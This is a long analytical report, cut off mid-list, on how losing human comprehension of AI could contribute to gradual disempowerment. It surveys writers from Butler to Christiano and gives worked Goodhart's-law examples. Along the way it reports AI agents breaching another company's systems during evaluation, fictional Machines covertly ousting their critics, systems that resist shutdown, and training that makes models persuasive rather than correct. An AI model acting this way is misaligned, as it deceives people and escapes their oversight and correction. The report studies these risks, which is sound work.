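# Loss of human comprehension as a mechanism in gradual disempowerment scenarios

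## What it means to understand a system, to control it and to lose either

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence without a machine or its owner suddenly seizing power. Firms, governments and households would hand over one task after another because AI does each of them better or more cheaply, until people no longer steer the economy or the state. Some versions of the hypothesis hardly depend on people's ignorance of how AI systems work. Others, such as Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, give ignorance a large role, because people rely on systems they cannot follow and so cannot correct.

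Loss of understanding might cause loss of control, only accompany it, or mark the stage after which nobody can undo it. Which of these holds depends a good deal on what "understanding" and "control" mean, and writers on the subject often use these terms loosely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length often never say what control is.

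### Three parts of comprehension

In this report, comprehending a system means being able to explain why it does what it does, judge whether its results are good, and predict what a change to it would do. Someone who has one of these abilities usually has the others, but not always.

Imagine a city where an AI system plans the police patrols. It takes in emergency calls, arrest records and the calendar of local events, and every evening it decides how many officers will patrol which streets the next day, and at what hours. Suppose first that the system is a large neural network, a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. The police chief doesn't know why four officers are standing outside a closed-down cinema on a Tuesday. The city has lost the ability to explain the plans, but it has kept the other two abilities. The chief knows that robbery is down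 from a yearly survey that asks residents whether they have been robbed, and the department has learned from long use roughly what happens when it tells the system to give burglary more weight.

The city could instead use a one-line formula, published on its website, that sends patrols where last month's crime reports came from. Anyone could explain the formula and work out how counting weekend reports double would change tomorrow's plan. But if the council has cut the survey, it has only reported crime to go on, which depends on where officers are and whether residents still think it worth calling. If the figure falls, nobody can tell whether crime has fallen too. Reported crime is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the thing they care about, and a city that has only the proxy can no longer judge the results of its policing. AI training can produce the same gap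 between proxy and goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

The council can also lose the ability to predict the effects of a change, even with the formula public and the survey restored. By now insurers set premiums from the patrol plan, shops choose their opening hours based on those premiums, and burglars adjust to what they read on the website. The council can explain every line of yesterday's plan and measure how the year went, but it can't predict what would happen if it moved a fifth of the patrols across the river, because that depends on how everyone who has adapted to the present arrangement would respond.

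People can also overestimate how well they can predict a system's behavior. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) cite a 2017 experiment on a program that classified small images with 86 percent accuracy. By altering a single pixel, the experimenters could make the program misclassify 68 percent of the images. The accuracy figure was correct for the test, but people who knew it still had little idea how the program would behave after a change too small to matter to a human viewer. Today's programs are far better, but a high test score still doesn't guarantee that people can predict what a program will do.

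Critch and Krueger define comprehension more narrowly, as people's grasp of how a system works and how it will behave. This definition covers explaining and predicting but not judging results. The omission matters for a city that can read every line of its formula and still not know whether the formula gives good results.

### Control, and how far it needs comprehension

Control is the ability to set and change a system's goals and to stop the system, and to have those changes take effect. It differs from comprehension, and people can have either without the other. Most drivers can steer well without being able to explain how a gearbox works. Astronomers can explain Jupiter's orbit and predict its position centuries ahead, but they cannot change the orbit.

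Drivers who cannot explain how a car works still understand it in part. They have foresight, because they know which way the car will go when they turn the wheel, and judgment, because they can see whether they are still on the road. They lack explanation, but they can usually get that from a mechanic. If the wheel turned the car left or right at random, they would lose foresight and, with it, control.

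Chin and colleagues arrive at something similar from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four requirements:

- the ability to set goals and reset them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
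- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

People judge and foresee a system's behavior largely so that they can sense what is happening and decide what to do. Control requires both sensing and deciding, so it includes some comprehension, and the two are not fully separate quantities that happen to move together. Explanation is the part of comprehension that control can most easily do without.

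They add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. In the imagined city, the chief may have lost control of patrol planning while the mayor, who can cancel the contract, still controls the police. They also hold that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, since disruption is enough.

Their definition is wider than the one used here because it concerns getting what one wants, not only directing a particular machine. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. A separate word for this wider loss is useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which named the hypothesis, calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A city can lose control of its patrol software without its residents being disempowered in this sense, if they still have wages,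 votes and lawyers. Chin and colleagues observe that much of the literature implies that losing control of AI systems would lead to losing influence over the world, without showing how.

### Comprehension, instruction and the off switch

ARCHES treats the whole relation between people and AI as one of delegation, and holds that successful delegation takes three human capabilities. Comprehension is one. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control, in the narrower sense that Critch and Krueger give the word, is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Shutting a system down, repairing it and dismantling it are their examples. (Control in the sense defined above takes in both their instruction and their control.)

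They illustrate the scheme with a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice needs some grasp of how Bob works and what he can do, and she needs to explain her wishes in a way he will follow. She also needs to be able to revoke his building pass or fire him if he ignores or badly misreads her, which she can do without understanding why he did so. The other employees will then typically stop going along with his plans.

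On this scheme, control is a backstop for when people do not understand what is going on. Losing comprehension would be expensive and embarrassing but not much worse if the backstop always worked, and Critch and Krueger do not think it does. They write that "just turn it off" is a fine rule for simple machines, but it fails if a system is so embedded in something like food distribution that shutting it down is politically impossible, or if the system can carry out strategies to prevent the shutdown. Neither obstacle is a lack of understanding, since everybody might know exactly what the food distribution system was doing wrong and how to shut it down. This fits their expectation that research on comprehension will help research on control but will not replace it.

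In the city, the fallback is a sergeant with a map who can draw up tomorrow's patrols by hand. Whether the department still has that sergeant depends more on staffing than on how well anyone understands the AI.

### Structural risk

A city might let the last such sergeant go without anyone doing anything wrong. In the late 2010s, people commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who use these categories tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and interactions rather than from one bad actor or one fault.

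They distinguish the categories by what would have to change to reduce the risk. Misuse mostly goes away if the criminal loses the motive or access, and an accident becomes less likely if the engineer is more careful or more competent. A risk is structural when changing any one agent's behavior would barely affect it. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

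One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. On a reading that historians still debate, the trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This helped to start and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Another example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car, whose vision commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

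The Uber case is a less pure example than the railways, since one stubborn engineer might have kept the brake on. But it is more instructive about comprehension, because the engineers knew what they were turning off, and understanding the car better would not have removed their reason for doing so.

The same pressure could act on the city. A mayor who distrusts the planning system can refuse to buy it, but if neighboring cities buy it and publish lower crime figures, voters may well choose a mayor who will. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify political and economic disempowerment as this kind of risk, which they call systemic, and note that it does not require any single AI system to behave badly. This category can obscure responsibility. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarks that people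 call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. That is sometimes true, but a negligent company would also want people to believe it.

### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit, distinguished passive loss of control from active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or when they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The report noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study".

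In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues devote the chapter on loss of control to the active kind and define the passive kind only in a footnote, as people adopting AI widely and losing control because they rely on it too heavily for decisions or other functions that matter to society. The definition no longer mentions opacity. The omission may only reflect the brevity of a footnote, but the two wordings suggest different mechanisms. Under the 2025 wording, failure to understand is one way people lose control, whereas under the 2026 wording a city could understand its patrol planner perfectly and still lose control because it had no other means of planning patrols. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) still uses the older idea, attributing passive loss to decisions that grow too complex or opaque for people to oversee.

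Most official attention in 2026 has gone elsewhere. After AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a United Nations expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as people's inability to steer an autonomous AI system dependably, keep it within limits or shut it down. This definition does not include understanding, and the incident was an active loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, lists gradual, systemic change among the routes to loss of control.

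The evidence for the passive route is thin so far. Bengio and colleagues report findings that individuals lose skills and defer too readily to automated advice. But they call it "highly speculative" that such effects could add up across a society until they cross some threshold, and they say methods to detect this are lacking.

### Three roles for lost comprehension

Lost comprehension could play any of three roles in such a process, and each has its own test.

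Loss of comprehension is a cause of lost control if restoring comprehension alone would restore control. For example, a city council may be unhappy with the city's patrols but unable to change them. Its comprehension could become perfect overnight while its contract, staff and budget stayed the same. If the council could then write the right instruction and the patrols moved, ignorance was the obstacle.

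Loss of comprehension is a symptom if something else caused both it and the loss of control. Suppose the city dismissed its planners to pay for the system. The planners understood patrols and could have run them without the vendor. Even with perfect comprehension, the council would now have nobody to fix the problems it saw. ARCHES describes one hazard in which the loss of comprehension is a cause and another in which it is a symptom. In human enfeeblement, people who lean on AI grow mentally weaker until they mismanage dangerous technology. In economic displacement, companies that run without people sustain an economy among themselves, and humanity loses its "trade leverage" over them. People might well stop understanding that economy too, but understanding it would not give them bargaining power.

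Losing comprehension is a point of no return if people can recover control before it happens and cannot afterwards. For some years the city could ask its retired planners to come back and teach. Once they are dead, and the records exist only in a form that the system alone can process, the city may be unable to recover control. Where the point of no return lies depends on how strictly one reads "cannot". Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its taxonomy on the difference between those two. A city that could regain control at enormous expense has not passed a point of no return. Critch and Krueger use a very strict standard, which they call "unstoppable": no group of living humans could stop or reverse the change, even if every one of them agreed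 to try. A looser standard suits gradual disempowerment, under which the point of no return has passed once no realistic human action would restore control, whether or not anyone notices. This includes a world in which people could stop the machines if they agreed to, but never will agree. Such a world is easier to fall into than the one Critch and Krueger describe, and much harder to recognize from inside.

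Checking whether restored comprehension restores control can miss a cause. Ignorance may have led to the loss of control, but removing it years later may not help because contracts and budgets have since been built around the system. If control does not return, we also have to ask whether it would have lasted had comprehension never been lost. The answer may differ for each of the three parts of comprehension. A council that cannot tell that crime has risen has no reason to adjust the system, so losing the ability to judge results could be a cause in a city where losing the ability to explain them was only a symptom.

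## Warnings about dependence on machines nobody understands, 1863 to 2000

The worry that people will become unable to give up machines they need is much older than the computer. Its main statements, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Bill Joy in 2000, mix the claim that people will not understand the machines with the claim that people will not be able to live without them. Either claim could be true without the other, and the writers differ widely in how much weight they give each.

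### Butler and the machines people cannot give up

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals ever had. He wrote that people select the machines that serve them best and keep adding a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will do for machines what intellect has done for people. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

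Butler didn't expect this to be unpleasant, because owners treat useful animals well and machines need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. That need would give people some leverage, but Butler saw that it would end once machines could reproduce without human help. He joked about this, imagining the public's delight at "a fertile union between two steam engines", but the same condition is important in later versions of the argument.

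Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. He added that any objection that this is impossible would prove that "the mischief is already done". This doesn't follow, because destroying the machines might be impossible either because nobody has the power to do it or only because nobody is willing to give them up. A society that could destroy its looms but keeps them because it wants cloth can still change its mind. Ignorance plays almost no part in the letter. Victorian engineers understood steam engines very well, and on Butler's account that understanding would not have helped.

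Butler recalled in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that this letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The narrator finds a country whose people scrapped their machinery after reading a scholar's treatise on the danger, and three chapters reproduce the treatise. The treatise contains two premises that the letter lacks. The first is that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished at once, down to knives and clothing. The second is that anyone who stops improving machines falls behind competitors who carry on, so no individual can safely opt out.

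Butler also presented the opposing view through a second Erewhonian writer, who replies that machines are just limbs kept outside the body, so that a spade is a longer forearm. Losing an arm would be a disaster, but nobody concludes that their arms rule them. The reply is good because it shows that dependence alone is not subjection, which also requires that the thing people depend on can act independently of them.

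The Erewhonians' history also weakens the six-week claim. They destroyed only inventions from the previous 271 years, and they survived because they still had the older tools.

### Forster and Asimov: two machines beyond anyone's grasp

Ignorance is central to E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and a single worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Its dead designers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion, but nobody alive understands the whole or can predict what the parts will do together. Forster attributes this to specialization rather than stupidity, since the better people know their own duties on the Machine, the less they know of their neighbors' duties.

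Well before the Machine breaks down, the authorities abolish respirators, without which people cannot survive on the surface, outside the Machine. Hardly anyone minds, because visiting the surface has come to seem pointless and slightly vulgar. Later, small faults appear: gasping noises in the music, stinking bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs. When none come, they get used to the faults, and one character ends up hearing the gasps as part of the melody. By then people have also lost the ability to judge the results, because their standards have fallen along with the quality of the service.

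Then the beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. The Machine stops and the people who live in it die, leaving only outcasts on the surface alive.

Ignorance is one cause of the disaster in Forster's story. A few people who understood the Mending Apparatus could have repaired it while only the music was affected. But the breakdown led to mass death because people had no respirators. The disaster also happens without a rival to humanity, since the Machine has no plans of its own and nobody gains the control that people lose.

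Isaac Asimov also imagined machines that nobody understands, but with a good outcome. In *The Evitable Conflict* (Asimov, 1950), a short story that also closes his collection *I, Robot*, four Machines plan the world economy, one for each region. Engineers used one electronic brain to help calculate a more complicated one, then used that to calculate the next, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. The director of research admits that no human could check them. The Machines work nonetheless, and there is no unemployment, shortage or war. All four obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction.

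Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small errors, including a surplus of 20,000 tons of steel, a canal that is two months late and a mercury mine that is producing too little. Since nobody can inspect the Machines, he asks one of them to account for the steel, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Byerley suspects that a society of powerful men who resent the Machines is ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behavior, tells him that the Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations. She says they are producing the errors deliberately to ease their opponents out of important posts, because losing the Machines would harm humanity more than a few demotions would.

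Byerley protests that mankind has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand. Her objection applies to every author in this history, and it is partly right, since nobody in 1950 could explain the world economy or predict it well. But people who cannot explain a slump can still strike or vote out a government. The Machines in the story also arrange for their critics to lose their jobs, which no slump has done.

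Asimov left people one kind of work that the Machines could not yet do. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with the tongue. They cannot explain how they reach a grade, so nobody can turn their skill into data for a Machine. This lack of understanding gives the buyers leverage, but only until somebody works out what they are doing.

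### Wiener and the speed of understanding

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) responds to people who dismissed Butler by arguing that a machine can put out only what someone has put into it. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long this would take. Understanding a machine after it has finished its task is too late to be of use, like a driver reacting after the car has hit the wall.

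People can therefore control a machine only if they can see what it is doing and intervene before it can do serious damage. Faster machines leave less time for this, while human reactions stay about as slow as before.

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The program reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that this kind of automation deprives designers and operators of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

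He compared the result to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles and motor nerves but fall over because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. He said ataxia can disable a person as badly as paralysis. In his industrial example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time in those six months. People who depend on a machine have the opposite problem, closer to paralysis, because they may know what is wrong and still be unable to act on it.

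Wiener concluded that, since operators might not be able to intervene in time, they had better be quite sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He did not think the danger was inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called it "essentially intellectual laziness". In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, he warned that the future would be a struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not "a comfortable hammock" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

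Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* says that the press of the time portrayed Wiener as a better-informed Butler, while larger players in the industry pushed back.

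Samuel was right that his program wanted nothing, but Wiener had not said that it did. His complaint was that people could not follow it fast enough. The program itself shows how both men could be right. It scored a position by adding up weighted features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the board, such as control of the center, and each w is the weight the program had learned to give it. Samuel's program used sixteen such terms at a time. He could print and read the list, so he could still explain his program, but he could not foresee its moves well enough to avoid losing to it. A modern neural network has billions of weights, and a person learns very little from reading them.

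Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) held that AI was neither a myth nor a threat, and that people should delegate some of their perplexing problems to machines. Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. That good is evidence against anyone who expected a disaster by 1981, but only weak evidence against Butler, who thought people become dependent on machines because machines do them good.

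### Weizenbaum and Winner: complexity without clever machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that what Wiener had feared was already happening with ordinary software. He had been alarmed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he observed that teams write large systems over many years, and that most of the programmers have moved on by the time a system comes into use. By then, he argued, no person or small group understands how it works.

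Weizenbaum drew two consequences. First, nobody can say what criteria the system's decisions are based on. Second, the system becomes immune to change. People add to it but never dare to rebuild it, because any substantial alteration might break it in a way that nobody could repair. This second point is his main contribution. It shows how ignorance, particularly the loss of foresight, leads directly to loss of control, even when the machine is neither fast nor intelligent.

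One of his examples is the secret American bombing of Cambodia. The military had Pentagon computers turn genuine strike reports into false ones, and senior officials with access to the secret output believed it because it came from the computer. These officials trusted the machine too much, but somebody understood the system well enough to make it falsify the reports.

Weizenbaum also overstated how permanent the problem was. In the late 1990s, companies and governments around the world had to find and fix two-digit years in decades-old programs before the year 2000, often long after the programmers had retired. The repairs are commonly estimated to have cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they largely worked. People could restore lost comprehension when they had a deadline and enough money.

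By Weizenbaum's time, the complaint that technology had escaped human control was common. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, connects it with the spread of automation, noting that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had made to serve them. The microbiologist René Dubos said that technology cannot escape human control in theory, but that in practice it is "proceeding on an essentially independent course".

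Both remarks appear in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner asked what such statements could mean if machines have no will. He answered that technologies work only when their surroundings meet certain conditions. A power grid needs fuel, trained staff, rights of way and customers who use electricity in predictable ways, and a society that has built one must keep meeting those needs. People then adjust their aims to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Each person also understands a shrinking share of the devices they use, and citizens who cannot follow a system cannot say much about how it should change. In Winner's account, the same complexity increases both ignorance and dependence, and neither has to come first.

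Winner proposed an unusual remedy, which was to use Luddism, named after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as a way of finding things out. People should deliberately disconnect a technology for a while to learn what it does for them, what they lose by using it and how much they need it. A power failure that blacked out much of the northeastern United States in 1965 had already provided a small, accidental test. As Hong recounts, the critic Lewis Mumford cited a magazine report that New Yorkers were "more alive than ever" that night. But the power soon came back, so the report could not show how they would have responded to a blackout of several months.

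### The argument from dependence

The most compact version of the argument appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, an essay by Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed the essay, and *The Washington Post* did so that September. Most of the essay argues for revolution against industrial society. The passage on machines takes up a few paragraphs and doesn't support that revolution or the murders.

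It reached the technology industry through Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, who quoted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there without at first knowing who had written it. He then quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

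Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He then considered two cases: the machines decide without human oversight, or a small elite keeps control of them. The argument from dependence belongs to the first case. He did not claim that people would choose to hand over power or that machines would seize it. People would drift, by steps that can be set out as premises:

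1. On more and more matters, machines make decisions that turn out better than human ones.
2. When a machine decides a matter better, people let it decide.
3. Society and its problems grow more complex, until people can no longer competently make the decisions that keep the system running.
4. By then people need the system to keep running in order to live.
5. Therefore they cannot switch the machines off, since "turning them off would amount to suicide", and they have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide.

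The argument's conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is about need, though readers often take the whole argument to be about ignorance because the third premise sounds that way. If people understood every decision perfectly but could not make decisions quickly enough, or in large enough numbers, to keep food and power flowing, switching off the machines would still be suicide. People could switch off machines that only ran chess tournaments and lose nothing but the chess, even if nobody understood how those machines worked.

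Asimov's story had already separated dependence on machines from ignorance of how they work. Nobody in it can check the Machines, and for years this does no visible harm. Calvin then explains to Byerley what they are doing and why, but he is still unable to act, because the Machines run the economy and wrecking them would wreck everyone's livelihood. Ignorance is not what stops him, since understanding the Machines does not restore his control. The case isn't perfectly clean, because Calvin admits that she is guessing and the Machines also work against their opponents, but knowing more about them would still not give Byerley another way to feed three billion people.

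Ignorance does matter to the last clause of the argument, that we must accept everything the machines decide. That doesn't follow from being unable to switch them off, because people who cannot do without a system may still be able to correct it while it runs, as cities do with water supplies. Kaczynski's argument also requires that people cannot tell what to correct, or that the machines will not accept correction.

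The second premise is weaker than it looks, since people often keep a decision for themselves because of pride, law or distrust, even when a machine would do better. The natural way to strengthen it is to add Butler's point about competition, that a firm that refuses to delegate loses business to one that does. The fourth premise does not distinguish switching off every machine at once, which is plainly suicidal, from switching off one of them or going back to last year's version, which is not. Whether these smaller steps remain possible depends on spare capacity and trained people, a question that later accounts of irreversibility take up.

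### Replies to Kaczynski and Joy

Kurzweil thought Kaczynski had described some real dangers but proposed an impossible solution. He wrote that there are too many people and too little nature left for them to go back to. This is a sound answer to the call for revolution, but with it Kurzweil comes close to conceding the argument from dependence, because it amounts to saying that humanity can no longer live without its technology.

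Joy reported that he asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with machines, and got a different reply. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well have been right, but the people in Forster's story also got used to foul bath water as the Machine failed. If the danger is drift, people's readiness to accept each step is part of the problem.

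Joy feared self-replicating technologies more than dependence. He worried that engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might copy themselves beyond anyone's power to stop them, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered him the same year in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They accused him of tunnel vision, arguing that he had projected technology forward in a straight line and left out society, although the two shape each other. Genetically modified food, for example, had recently seemed unstoppable until consumers and governments resisted and the companies had to retreat. Brown and Duguid also thought the robots Joy feared were much further off than he supposed, which would postpone the first premise rather than refute it.

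Brown and Duguid's main point concerns the word "drift". If people notice where they are heading and push back, the second premise fails, and Kaczynski's passage doesn't show that they won't. But shoppers who rejected modified soybeans could buy other food, and many saw no benefit in the new kind. People come to depend on technologies that they like and that work well, so they have less reason to resist and, after some years, fewer alternatives. Their reply is strongest early in the process, while refusing is still easy.

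## How measurable goals outrun human understanding

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid expected people to notice where technology was taking them and push back. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described how people might notice, push back for years and lose anyway. In Part I of his essay *What failure looks like*, optimization becomes far more powerful, but mainly for goals that somebody can measure. Part I involves no machine rebellion, though Part II, on AI systems that seek influence, comes closer to one. Christiano assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

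### Goals that trial and error can reach

Christiano begins with a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model of Bob's behavior and search for whatever will get him to vote for her. Nobody needs to know why a message works, because the campaign can measure the result within weeks.

Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is a different kind of task. It means helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, and no quick count can settle that. Data still helps, but somebody has to understand what the data means and why a given step would lead to a good outcome. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

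| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Giving them more knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The last pair shows that control also has a proxy. An investor can watch a portfolio grow for years while losing the ability to use it.

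The goals on the left are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. People need understanding to reach the goals on the right, but search can replace it for those on the left. People could therefore lose ground even if they understood their world as well as they did in 2019, because their reasoning would be competing with something that had improved much faster.

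Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, asked in October 2019 why anyone should single out measurability. In a full critique that December, the same writer argued that machine learning was uneven in other ways too. It did well where data was plentiful and badly where a task required reasoning about causes. A country's economic output, for instance, is easy to measure but provides only a few hundred data points, too few to train a large network. A commenter replied that learning systems would probably overcome the other limits in time, and that getting them to do what people mean rather than what people measure looked hardest.

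That reply has held up fairly well. Developers now train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that this scales because automatic tests determine the reward, so no human has to judge the work. METR, which evaluates the most advanced models, found in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* that agents were significantly weaker on tasks that are hard to "hill-climb", meaning tasks that give no score to improve against step by step. This was true in early 2026, and the gap may not last.

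### How a proxy comes apart from its target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Economists also study the closely related principal-agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats both as closely related to the problem of specifying an AI system's goals.

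Christiano's example of reported crime shows how the law works. Let A be the number of crimes committed in a year and r the share that ends up in police records. Reported crime is then

R = r × A

A police department can lower R by lowering A, which means preventing crime, or by lowering r, perhaps by making victims fill in long forms. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the choice matters:

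| | Actual crimes | Share recorded | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| After a year of preventing crime | 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
| After a year of discouraging reports | 11,000 | 20% | 2,200 |

Actual crime rises in the last row because the police cannot investigate burglaries that nobody reports. A mayor who sees only the final column will miss this increase and promote the wrong police chief.

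Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the real example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, which influences officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took the figures from a podcast, so they are rough. If they are right, crime did fall, but only about half as much as the proxy showed.

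A simple model of search shows how this happens. Suppose the department tries many strategies and keeps the one that lowers R most. Each strategy has a random effect on actual crime and an independent random effect on recording, both following a bell curve. If their typical sizes (standard deviations) are σ_A and σ_r, then the share of the fall in R that represents a real fall in crime is, on average,

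σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_r²)

With σ_A at 1 percent and σ_r at 3 percent, the real share is a tenth. The best of ten strategies lowers reported crime by about 5 percent and actual crime by about half a percent. The best of a million strategies lowers them by about 15 percent and 1.5 percent. Searching more strategies widens the gap between reported and actual crime, as Christiano predicts, but residents still end up slightly safer. This mild form of Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust statistics, but it doesn't show that anyone will be worse off.

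*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy goal that competes for resources with the things it leaves out. A person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only J of them. The robot then shifts resources from the other features to those J for as long as doing so raises its score.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is that the squares of the four numbers may add up to no more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement quality alone. Suppose it starts with much more of the two unmeasured features:

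| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value also rises at first, because the system was short of revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level. Anyone who evaluated the system halfway through would have correctly called it a success at that point.

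Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. If the process settles down, every feature the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible value. And under certain conditions the loss has no floor. However bad an outcome one names, pursuing an incomplete goal far enough leads to something at least that bad. The conditions are strict:

- The features compete for limited resources, so that lowering one always makes room for another.
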